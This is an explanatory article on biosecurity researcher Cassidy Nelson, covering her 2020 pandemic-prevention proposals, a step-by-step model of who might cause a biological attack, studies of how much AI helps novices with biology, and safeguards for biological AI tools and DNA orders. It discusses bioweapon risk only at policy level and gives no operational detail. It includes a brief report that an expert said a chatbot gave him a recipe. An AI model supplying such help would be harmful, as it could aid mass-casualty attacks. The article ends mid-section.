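# Cassidy Nelson on AI-enabled biological risk and UK biosecurity policy

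## Cassidy Nelson's career and her 2020 proposals for stopping pandemics

Cassidy Nelson is a doctor turned biosecurity researcher who leads biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London. Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents, and in UK policy it also covers natural outbreaks. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) lists a future pandemic and a malicious attack among the country's top catastrophic risks and groups both under biosecurity.

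Much of her recent work concerns artificial intelligence, and she and her colleagues deal with two kinds of system. General-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can help with many tasks. AI-enabled biological tools (BTs) are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. The two have different makers and users, which is one reason to govern them separately. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has written proposals for BTs alone. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, also discusses each kind in turn.

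### From hospital medicine to policy

Nelson studied neuroscience and developmental biology and then medicine at the University of Queensland, and later took a Master of Public Health at Melbourne. She spent five years in clinical medicine in Australia and a little under one in communicable disease control. In 2016, four years out of medical school and unsure which specialty to enter, she searched online for ways to have more impact with her career. She found 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and is part of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited time and money. She told this story on the organisation's podcast, in *Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). She had come to find it limiting that a hospital doctor, however efficient, sees one patient at a time. This led her first to public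 health, and career coaching from 80,000 Hours then turned her towards biosecurity, where an unlikely event could kill enormous numbers of people.

She joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity, and co-led its biosecurity team. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. While at FHI, Nelson co-wrote evidence to Parliament (2019), a paper on the steps of a biological attack (2020) and the *Future Proof* report on extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page *Angus Mercer* lists her as an author of the report, alongside the philosopher Toby Ord and nine others. She also advised the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in Washington.

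She also began a doctorate on how to detect pandemics of new pathogens, working in Michael Bonsall's Mathematical Ecology Research Group, according to her University of Oxford profile. As part of this work, she studied the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that doctors diagnosed by symptoms because they had no good test. She told the podcast that the WHO's case definition identified only 26% of the people who had the disease.

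Nelson was still a doctoral candidate when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) hired her, according to the centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. CLTR is an independent non-profit, co-founded by Angus Mercer, that works on biosecurity, AI and how governments manage extreme risks. The minister Lord Vallance (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Genetics* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI and engineering biology policy, "regularly engages" with CLTR. The centre's *Our Team* page listed Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy in 2024, and by April 2026 her title was Director of Biosecurity Policy.

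Her current work extends well beyond AI. In *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, she worked with Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) to try to separate research that would help governments prepare for mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) from research that would bring its creation closer. Such organisms could evade many immune defences, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page quotes a United Nations advisory board's warning of a "catastrophic threat to humanity".

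### What she expected of COVID-19

Robert Wiblin recorded the podcast interview on 11 February 2020. By then doctors had confirmed about 43,000 cases of the new coronavirus, more than 99% of them in China, and just over 1,000 people had died. Nelson was about to advise UK officials on pandemic policy. Wiblin first asked her where the outbreak was heading, but they spent most of the interview discussing twelve ideas from her Oxford group.

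Her main forecast, that governments were unlikely to stop the virus as they had stopped SARS after about 8,000 cases, was right. She thought the outbreak might peak and vanish within a year or so, or the virus might become endemic and return in waves, as seasonal coronaviruses do. The second happened, but she deserves only modest credit because she had given no odds for either. She did better in suspecting that the virus was already spreading undetected outside China. Within two weeks, doctors in northern Italy had found an outbreak well under way. She also distrusted the apparent slowdown in China, because officials might be counting only a small share of cases. Two days later, Hubei province changed its case definition and added more than 13,000 cases at once.

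Some of her other remarks held up less well. As cases rose despite the quarantine of whole cities, she wondered whether "19th century public health just doesn't work", meaning isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts. China's reported cases then fell steeply within weeks, though she had passed on a forecast from Imperial College London's modellers that the national peak would come in two to three months. South Korea and New Zealand also suppressed their first waves, largely by applying old methods rigorously. She hoped London would never need large-scale social distancing, but the government locked the country down on 23 March.

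She said the outbreak was not a "global catastrophic biological risk", her field's term for the worst cases. Wiblin had in mind a disease that kills at least half of the people it infects. By that measure she was right, though the WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

The twelve proposals were mostly about the next pandemic. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Proposals |
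|---|---|
| Detect | Tests for any pathogen, known or unknown; environmental surveillance; faster sharing of outbreak data |
| Treat | Vaccine platforms; broad-spectrum drugs |
| Plan | A national plan for any severe pandemic; evidence-based rules on travel bans; regular exercises; a coordinating body |
| Prevent | Disclosure of laboratory accidents; DNA synthesis screening; oversight of dual-use research |

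### Detection

Nelson was most excited by the idea of hospitals using metagenomic sequencing to test for infection. The standard method, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), copies a known stretch of a pathogen's genetic code until there is enough to detect, so it only finds pathogens that someone has already designed a test for. With metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory instead reads all the DNA in a patient's sample, discards the human part (about 98%, she said) and compares the rest with databases of known viruses and bacteria. If nothing matches, the patient may have something new. She said the world takes about 20 days on average after the first cases to notice an outbreak of a new disease. Hospitals might catch the first handful of cases if they sequenced samples from patients with severe, unexplained illness.

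The testing rules also bothered Nelson. In early 2020, patients could get a test only if they had a link to Wuhan or to a confirmed case, or had severe pneumonia with no other explanation. Mild cases went undetected, so nobody could work out the true fatality rate. People with mild symptoms may also infect more people than the very ill do, because they keep going out.

Nelson acknowledged that her preferred technique, nanopore sequencing, faced obstacles. It identifies the letters of DNA from electrical signals as a strand passes through a tiny pore. It made more errors than rival methods, the chemicals were expensive, and an ordinary emergency doctor could not interpret the results. She suggested prizes for cheaper chemicals, and agreed with Wiblin that it would help if the National Health Service promised to buy machines once they were good enough. COVID-19 partly supported the idea. Chinese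 scientists identified the virus by sequencing samples from early patients, but the mass testing that followed used PCR and cheap rapid tests. Nelson pointed out that the PCR test had come quickly only because the virus was so similar to SARS. A test for a pathogen from an unfamiliar family would have taken longer.

Environmental surveillance would apply the same sequencing to air in airports, or to wildlife that comes into contact with people, before anyone falls ill. The United States had tried something similar after the 2001 letter attacks. Its BioWatch machines tested for about eight pathogens, raised many false alarms and often broke down. A harder problem is that scientists who find an unknown virus cannot tell from that alone whether it can infect a human cell. Nelson hoped that machine learning tools, of the kind now called BTs, would improve such predictions, but added that predicting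 which viruses are dangerous carries its own risks. Wiblin doubted that it would work at all. She agreed that it would need massive investment, and said that cutting the risk by 60% would already be a great gain.

Nelson also made a cheaper proposal, that governments agree before any emergency to publish anonymised case data, such as dates of first symptoms and numbers of tests. The International Health Regulations, which at the time of her talk had last been revised in 2005, require countries to report certain information to the WHO and limit what it may pass on. However, countries that share data openly can lose trade and travel. Detection remains a weak point. Six years after she spoke, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still use COVID-19 as a stress test to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems.

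### Vaccines and drugs

Developers usually start from a single pathogen and take 10 to 15 years or more to license a vaccine. A vaccine platform is a reusable method they can adapt to a range of viruses, so much of the work is done before a new virus appears. Companies had little reason to build a platform, because a vaccine can cost more than a billion dollars and the outbreak may never come. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body launched in 2017, was trying to fill that gap. It aimed to have a candidate vaccine ready for testing 16 weeks after a new pathogen was detected, and a million doses at 30 weeks. Nelson said that nobody had ever done this, and that it was still too slow for the pandemics that worried her.

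Vaccine development went better than she expected. The first volunteer received a candidate vaccine in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome, and the UK regulator authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. That vaccine used messenger RNA, which is a platform in her sense of the word. CEPI has since adopted a more ambitious goal. In *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*, the epidemiologist Azra Ghani describes it as safe, effective and accessible vaccines within 100 days. That is close to the old 16 weeks but far more demanding, because it requires a usable vaccine by the deadline.

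Broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, are harder to develop. Bacteria share processes such as cell division that one antibiotic can block in many species. Viruses reproduce inside human cells using the cells' own machinery, so a drug that attacks that machinery may harm the patient, and most antivirals act on a mechanism found in only a few viruses. Nelson suggested helping the immune system as another route, for instance by tagging viral particles so that it clears them. She thought two existing drugs showed some promise against the new coronavirus, mostly by luck. But large trials later in 2020 found that the antivirals doctors had first tried did little or nothing to prevent deaths. The first drug to save lives in a large trial was dexamethasone, a steroid that dampens the immune response. This is consistent with Nelson's remark that the immune system often does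 more damage than the pathogen.

### Planning, whatever the cause

Most countries with a pandemic plan had one for influenza, a disease for which vaccines already exist. Nelson wanted a plan for any pathogen that could be adjusted for how easily it spreads, by what route, how fast and after what incubation period. The plan would also set trigger points for changing strategy, because a health system already running at 95% of capacity cannot just expand the same response. Bringing every patient to hospital can also spread the disease. In Taiwan and a few other places, more than half of SARS patients caught it in a hospital. Testing and caring for mild cases at home would prevent some of these infections, and standby factories for masks, gloves and antibiotics would guard against broken supply chains. Her concerns about influenza plans and mask supplies proved correct during COVID-19. The UK's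 official inquiry found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Nelson argued that preventing natural pandemics differs sharply from preventing man-made ones, since stopping a virus from crossing over from animals has little in common with stopping a malicious person. Once a disease is spreading through a population, she said, the responses soon converge. She stressed this overlap partly because she thought governments would struggle to pass laws that helped only in a global catastrophe and did nothing about ordinary pandemics.

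Exercises would show where such a plan fails. Nelson had seen senior officials discover during a simulation that a vaccine would not arrive within weeks. She admitted that the effect on policy afterwards varied widely. To keep these efforts moving, she proposed a biosecurity leadership council modelled on the existing one for synthetic biology, while conceding that such councils can be active without having any effect. In its 2023 *Biological Security Strategy*, the UK government promised regular exercises and a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council.

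She most wanted governments to think harder about travel bans. Modelling after the 2009 swine flu pandemic suggested that a country which stopped more than 90% of travel from the source would delay its peak by about three weeks, without reducing the total number of cases. That delay helps little if a vaccine takes over a year and the health service cannot use the time. Bans also damage trade, including trade in medical supplies, and lead travellers to hide where they have been, so the testing rules miss them. Other governments learn that they will be punished for finding cases.

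She allowed an exception for a very severe disease and an island that could close its borders completely before local spread began. Wiblin objected that even an island must reopen eventually, and she agreed that closing would probably only delay its cases. Australia and New Zealand both closed their borders early, kept infections low through 2020 and vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely. Their experience showed that her exception was sound, and that delay was more useful than she thought because the vaccine came sooner than she expected.

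### Prevention

Nelson preferred stopping a pandemic to responding well to one, and three of her proposals concern laboratories and their suppliers. High-security laboratories disclosed little about their accidents, so nobody could say how often accidents happened or which safety rules worked. She could think of no argument for secrecy when asked, but she did point out that staff have a reason not to report an accident if the report can close their laboratory.

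In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer. In 2020, Nelson said, no country required this by law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were planning rules for the UK by August 2026. Many companies screened voluntarily at their own expense. Experts had to examine false alarms while customers expected delivery within a day, and it was unclear which authority a company should tell about a suspicious order. Firms that screened carefully also had to compete with firms that did not. Nelson thought governments would eventually need regulation, with controls on imports, but that it would have been easier ten years earlier, when the industry was small.

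Her third proposal was oversight of dual-use research, which scientists do for good ends but whose results others could use to cause harm. She worried that even if 99 out of 100 research groups decide against a dangerous experiment, the hundredth can still do it and publish, and the information can't be taken back. Ethics committees protect the volunteers and animals in a study, but hardly anyone weighs the risk to people outside it, who never agreed to take part. Wiblin feared that the problem was intractable and that experts would still be calling for more research in ten years. Nelson answered that the field lacked oversight, and she wanted people with biosecurity training involved when funders award grants, while experiments are running and before journals publish. The UK's 2018 Biological Security Strategy had called for someone to take charge of dual-use research, but Nelson said that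 two years later no one had been given the job.

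## How AI could make biological weapons easier to develop

Nelson's worry about the one research group in a hundred that goes ahead with a dangerous experiment is part of a larger question about who is most likely to cause a biological disaster. In June 2020, four months after the podcast interview, she and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at FHI, offered a mathematical answer in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* Nelson later applied the same step-by-step reasoning to AI.

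### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson describe a biological attack or accident as a chain of steps, all of which an actor (a person, group or state) has to complete. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on the subject, summarises this biorisk chain. It starts with an intention, which may be malicious or merely irresponsible. The actor then forms an idea, turns it into biological data, makes something physical from the data, tests it and releases it.

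In the model, an actor's chance of completing each step in the chain rises with its power, meaning its resources and skill, along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always succeed, so extra power matters most in the middle. Power follows a power-law distribution, in which weak actors are common and strong ones rare. For instance, each doubling of power might leave only a quarter as many actors.

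The steps are independent, so an actor with probability p of completing one step has probability p^N of completing N equally hard steps. If n actors are equally capable, the expected number of successes is n × p^N. Strong actors have a higher p than weak actors, but there are fewer of them.

Sandberg and Nelson found that if a disaster did happen, a powerful actor would probably have caused it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of required steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely cause. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the biggest obstacle.

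A toy example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors complete each step with probability 0.1, 10 strong actors do so with probability 0.9, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Removing one of the four steps multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten but the strong actors' by only 1.1, so the weak actors replace the strong ones as the main danger.

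Uplift is how much AI improves someone's chance of completing a task, compared with the help they would have without it. In the same calculation, if AI doubled the weak actors' chance at one step, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 2. If it doubled their chance at all four steps, they would rise to 16. The strong actors have less to gain, since even certain success at every step would only raise their expected successes from 6.6 to 10.

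Now suppose one of the four steps is so hard that weak actors complete it once in 100,000 attempts. Even if AI made the other three trivial, the expected number of successes among 10,000 weak actors would be only 0.1.

Both curves in the model are assumptions, and the model counts successful attacks without considering how many people each one kills. The first step, intention, also fits the S-shaped curve poorly, because skill and resources do not obviously make people want to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is a later attempt to base such a model on evidence. It uses past cases and expert estimates to work out what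 AI companies' test results imply about the risk of an attack.

### Where AI could help

In 2023, Sophie Rose and Nelson applied the step-by-step approach to AI in a CLTR report, *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. They followed the process from malicious intention to deliberate release and looked for where AI tools might make a difference. In *Report launch*, which announced the report, they wrote that they wanted "a more specific case for where and how" AI might contribute to misuse. A specific case is useful to governments because a general claim that AI helps with bioweapons gives officials little to act on. If the help comes at the step from data to physical material, officials can put a safeguard there, such as DNA screening.

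Nelson and Rose paid particular attention to BTs, the specialised tools, and sorted them by what they can do, how mature those abilities are and which applications carry a high risk of misuse. CLTR and the research organisation RAND later assessed individual tools in a Global Risk Index.

Nelson and Rose also warned that people could overstate the threat from AI or fail to recognise it. Overstating it might lead governments to restrict tools that scientists need to develop medicines, while overlooking it might leave the few dangerous tools without safeguards. Nelson and Rose hoped that more precise assessments would allow targeted controls "without stifling innovation".

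A general-purpose model can gather scattered information, write out a procedure and answer follow-up questions, so it can offer some help at many steps, including to people with little training. A BT mainly helps with design, and its user needs to know what to enter and how to interpret the output. Transformer's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and struggled to understand the entry.

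General-purpose models could raise weak actors' chances of completing the chain, and BTs could let strong actors make more harmful weapons than they could before. The 2020 model doesn't capture this added severity because it treats every success as equally harmful.

This division is becoming less clear. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, which Nelson co-wrote with Smith, Rose and colleagues, warns that BTs could help actors at several steps in developing a weapon. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, general-purpose models that carry out tasks with other software, could operate BTs. The agents managed the initial interactions, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Richard Moulange, a colleague of Nelson's at CLTR, told Transformer he expects that within a few years people will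 ask agents biological questions, and the agents will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

### Montague's objection

Michael Montague, a researcher at Johns Hopkins and FHI, thinks worry about weak actors is largely misplaced. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that one late step, finding out whether a newly engineered agent would spread in the outside world, is far harder than all the others, and that AI does not make it easier.

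Montague argues that spread depends much more on the environment than on the agent, so nobody can calculate it from the design. He compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI could not do. The actor therefore has to run real tests, which are slow and expensive, and repeat them after every change. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could succeed. Since states usually have easier ways to make war, he is most concerned about large, ideologically driven organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995.

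Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but he misdescribes their result. He says they held that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, they report that the most likely perpetrator is powerful, and that weak actors become more likely than powerful ones only as steps disappear. His own argument is an example of their finding about unequal steps, and it leads to their main conclusion. This error is surprising because he thanks both of them for critiquing earlier versions.

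His claim about the late step matters even if he has misread them. If it is true, controls on who can order DNA or use a BT will do little, because anyone able to afford the testing could get round them. He wants governments to concentrate on intelligence work to detect large weapons programmes. That would weaken the case for much of what Nelson recommends.

Montague explains well why the testing is hard, but he offers no measurements to support his very wide range. He also limits his argument to new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Someone who used a known disease could skip the testing. Montague replies that health officials would then know much better how to respond, which is a fair point about the risk of civilisation ending but less reassuring about an attack that kills thousands.

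AI may also help more with the last steps of weapons development than he allows. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood, and most evaluations test whether AI helps with design and production. Current models are good at logistics in some fields, but there is little evidence so far on whether this would matter in an attack.

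### What controlled studies have found

There was also little evidence on the earlier steps when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* appeared in December 2024. It described the existing studies as nascent, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. It concluded from the available literature that neither the general-purpose models nor the BTs of the time posed an immediate risk.

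*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two early experiments with similar results. OpenAI gave 100 participants questions about creating biological threats and compared those who had GPT-4 and the internet with those who had only the internet. GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. RAND had participants plan attacks with or without a general-purpose model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* concludes more cautiously that, in exercises like these, the models gave no detailed instructions for weapons but did offer guidance that might weaken some of the traditional barriers.

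Both experiments dealt with knowledge and planning. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work instead. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without general-purpose models for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, but the AI group tended to get further through the individual procedures.

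In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published a much more worrying result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on biological problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

The results are compatible because answering a hard biology question is different from doing the work by hand. Neither result establishes how dangerous the models are. Only nine people finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have given no benefit.

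A "modest" benefit could still matter if it occurred at every step. In the toy example, quadrupling the weak actors' chance at one step would raise their expected successes from 1 to 4, still fewer than the strong actors' 6.6. Adding a 1.4-fold gain at each of the other three steps would raise them to 11. The example is only illustrative, because accuracy on test questions is not the chance of completing a step in an attack. Hong and colleagues also measured completion of a whole series of steps directly and saw no such build-up.

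Specialists disagree about why AI helped novices so little in the laboratory trial. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and offers another explanation, that the AI often gave wrong advice. It also finds that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weaker evidence about those available at the end of 2026.

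The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from 100 experts, expresses more concern than the early studies. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, describes "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research since the 2025 edition. However, the report is a review of evidence, and it came out about two weeks before Hong and colleagues published the largest laboratory trial. It makes a strong case that the models have become more capable, but that does not establish how much of this capability an untrained person can turn into laboratory work.

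All four experiments tested general-purpose models on people who were mostly not attempting anything an expert attacker would do. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such tests measure the wrong thing, because uplift to experts matters more and happens earlier. The experiments also leave out BTs, the tools that most concerned Nelson and Rose in 2023.

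### Beyond the lone attacker

Nelson has criticised the attention that novices receive. In February 2026, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, published *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* in TIME. They argue that AI safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups.

Hersman and Nelson also think weapons other than pandemic viruses get too little attention. Chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person involve different technical steps from a pandemic virus, so they need their own tests. Some AI companies publish results on whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks, which could also kill many people. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores using AI for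 a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow".

Much of this fits the 2020 model. If powerful actors are the most likely perpetrators, evaluators should pay attention to states and organised groups. If chemical weapons have their own chain of steps, testing how much a model helps with viruses cannot show how much it helps with those steps. The rehearsal argument is weaker, because Hersman and Nelson say that the technical steps differ. What carries over would have to be something else, such as the ability to evade export controls and hide one's tracks, which they also mention. They give no example of an attacker who used AI to move from one kind of weapon to the other.

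There is also a reasonable case for focusing on lone attackers. An AI company wants to know how much danger its model adds, and a model can add little to the chances of actors who would probably succeed anyway. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that poorly resourced actors should take priority because many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

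That defence works only if AI leaves the scale of a powerful actor's attack unchanged. Moulange doubts that it will. He told 80,000 Hours that people should be "deeply concerned" about AI helping even a state such as Russia to build something worse than anything yet seen. His view supports Nelson's case for looking at states. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude chatbot for biological research that concerned the company. These users already had training, but five cases from one company cannot show who poses the greatest threat.

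Hersman and Nelson are less careful about how much difference AI has made. They state as fact that the barriers to engineering a pandemic "have been lowered". Their article opens with Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, who brought test tubes of potential ingredients to a White House briefing in 2023 and said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Because of his expertise, the demonstration is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do. Hong and colleagues published their null result six days after the article. Nelson's 2023 warning against overstating the threat applies to the article's claims.

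Al Mauroni, an American analyst of weapons of mass destruction, criticized the article more broadly in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He grants that an unrestricted model could help with the middle of the process, but he thinks that obtaining a suitable agent and dispersing it remain big obstacles, and that warnings about AI tend to leave them out. He also asks why an angry loner would choose such a difficult weapon when guns are easy to buy. Hersman and Nelson think the loner scenario already gets too much attention, so only his point about the obstacles counts against them, because it applies to small groups as well.

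Mauroni's best question is which states or groups would want AI for this purpose. He argues that states with biological weapons programmes could manage with what they already have, and he challenges anyone to name a terrorist group with such ambitions. Hersman and Nelson name none, but they explain that outsiders might struggle to do so because governments keep the relevant intelligence secret and AI companies hold the data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships to combine the two, which Mauroni doubts will happen. Even without such partnerships, others have begun to look beyond the lone attacker. RAND published nine strategies in August 2026 for dealing with a range of actors who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

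## Safeguards for biological AI tools and DNA orders

Nelson and her colleagues recommend restricting the biological AI tools that an actor might use to design something harmful and, later in the biorisk chain, screening orders for the DNA or RNA needed to make it. Nelson has also called for governments and AI companies to share information about suspicious users, which could expose an attacker at any step.

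### The 2024 proposals for biological tools

By 2024, governments and AI companies had started work on the misuse of general-purpose models. Writing for CLTR, James Smith, Sophie Rose, Richard Moulange and Nelson argued that AI-enabled biological tools (BTs) would probably need different measures, and made three recommendations to the UK government.

They wanted officials to assess the risks from BTs regularly by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. The results would help the government decide which standards to apply to which tools. Smith and colleagues proposed that DSIT and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, do this work. Such a review relies mostly on what developers publish, so it could miss a tool that a company or state keeps secret.

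They also recommended research into technical safeguards, meaning restrictions that developers build into a tool. Developers might prevent a BT from producing harmful sequences, block inputs related to the pathogens most likely to cause a pandemic, or reserve some of the tool's abilities for approved users. AISI would do some of the research, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, would pay for more. Nobody yet knew how well such restrictions would work in different kinds of BT.

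Finally, DSIT would write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily, while looking into other ways to encourage compliance. The least careful developers are the least likely to sign up, which is a weakness of voluntary commitments.

Smith and colleagues decided against two stronger measures. They thought it impractical to test individual BTs, although they considered such tests important for general-purpose models. The variety of BTs probably explains much of the difficulty. An evaluator can put the same questions to every chatbot, but a tool that models the immune system and one that plans experiments need different tests. Checking a BT's prediction may also take laboratory work, and nobody should do that work to confirm a dangerous prediction.

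They thought regulation was premature because no one understood the risks or the possible safeguards well enough to decide what a law should cover.

### The Global Risk Index

In 2025, CLTR and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index, an assessment of the kind the paper had proposed. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, explains the method. The researchers found 890 tools in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. They sorted these into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities. From those they chose 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They then gave each tool a composite score that took account of what it could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was.

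Thirteen of the 57 tools fell into the highest category, "Red", for which the researchers recommended action. Another 15 were "Amber", which meant case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that eight of the 13 Red tools are open source.

The researchers picked the 57 tools from the most advanced BTs, so it doesn't follow that almost a quarter of all BTs are dangerous. The score helps decide which tools to examine first, and doesn't measure whether anyone intends to misuse them.

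*AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* credits the index to Webster and colleagues (2025). The index's ratings are best read as the joint work of CLTR and RAND Europe, not as Nelson's personal judgements.

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated version, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Software will eventually search the web for new tools, and a language model will help sort them before experts review the most important ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. Developers will also have a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools, although RAND stresses that a good result will not certify a tool as safe. This comes close to the regular assessment that Smith and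 colleagues wanted, except that a research organisation would run it instead of the government.

Evaluating more than a thousand tools individually still looks impractical, but the index makes it feasible to start with the 13 priority tools, which Zakaria wants tested urgently. Those tests should probably include general-purpose models, too. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when a BT is connected to an AI system that can plan and reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a paper on such combinations in July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*.

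The case against regulation has weakened less. Governments know more about which tools are worrying, but there are few new safeguards they could require of developers. Stewart reports that only 3% of BTs had any safeguards in 2025. A law could require developers to assess tools before release, but it would be hard to write one that required a particular safeguard before researchers had shown that the safeguard worked.

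### Tools that anyone can download

Open release is the most serious problem for all the safeguards on BTs, because once a developer has published a tool, nobody can recall it or effectively restrict who uses it. Export controls on advanced chips might slow the development of a large general-purpose model, but they would do little to stop someone from building another BT, since many BTs need only modest computing power and public data.

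The safeguards can still help, because a developer can assess a new tool before publication and withhold its riskiest abilities, and five of the 13 Red tools were not open source. For the eight that were, the government has to rely on obstacles at other stages.

In July 2025, Nelson signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from a forum associated with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The other signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and staff from Anthropic and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. They warned that AI could help more people to cause harm and could increase the harm a skilled attacker could do. They thought that, without sufficient guardrails, tools for designing pathogens worse than those in nature could be feasible "within the next few years". They asked governments,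 companies and scientists to develop rules and technical protections but did not choose between them, which probably made it easier for such a varied group to sign.

### Pooling intelligence and user data

In their TIME article, Hersman and Nelson propose a safeguard based on monitoring users rather than restricting tools. They want partnerships in which people with security clearance would examine governments' classified intelligence alongside AI companies' user data. They concede that this would take innovation "beyond anything attempted before".

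The idea is sensible, but they leave open the hardest details, such as when a company could lawfully hand over a customer's conversations and how the partnership would protect biologists whose ordinary work looks suspicious. The idea would also work much better for chatbots than for open BTs, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can see how people use it, while the developer of a downloaded tool usually cannot.

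The UK has since partnered with AI companies on a new biosecurity lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will give the lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Both aims are close to what Nelson wanted in 2020, but the announced work does not include the exchange of intelligence and user data that she and Hersman proposed.

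### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Synthetic nucleic acid screening checks orders at the point where data becomes physical material, whether the buyer used a chatbot, an open biological AI tool or no AI at all.

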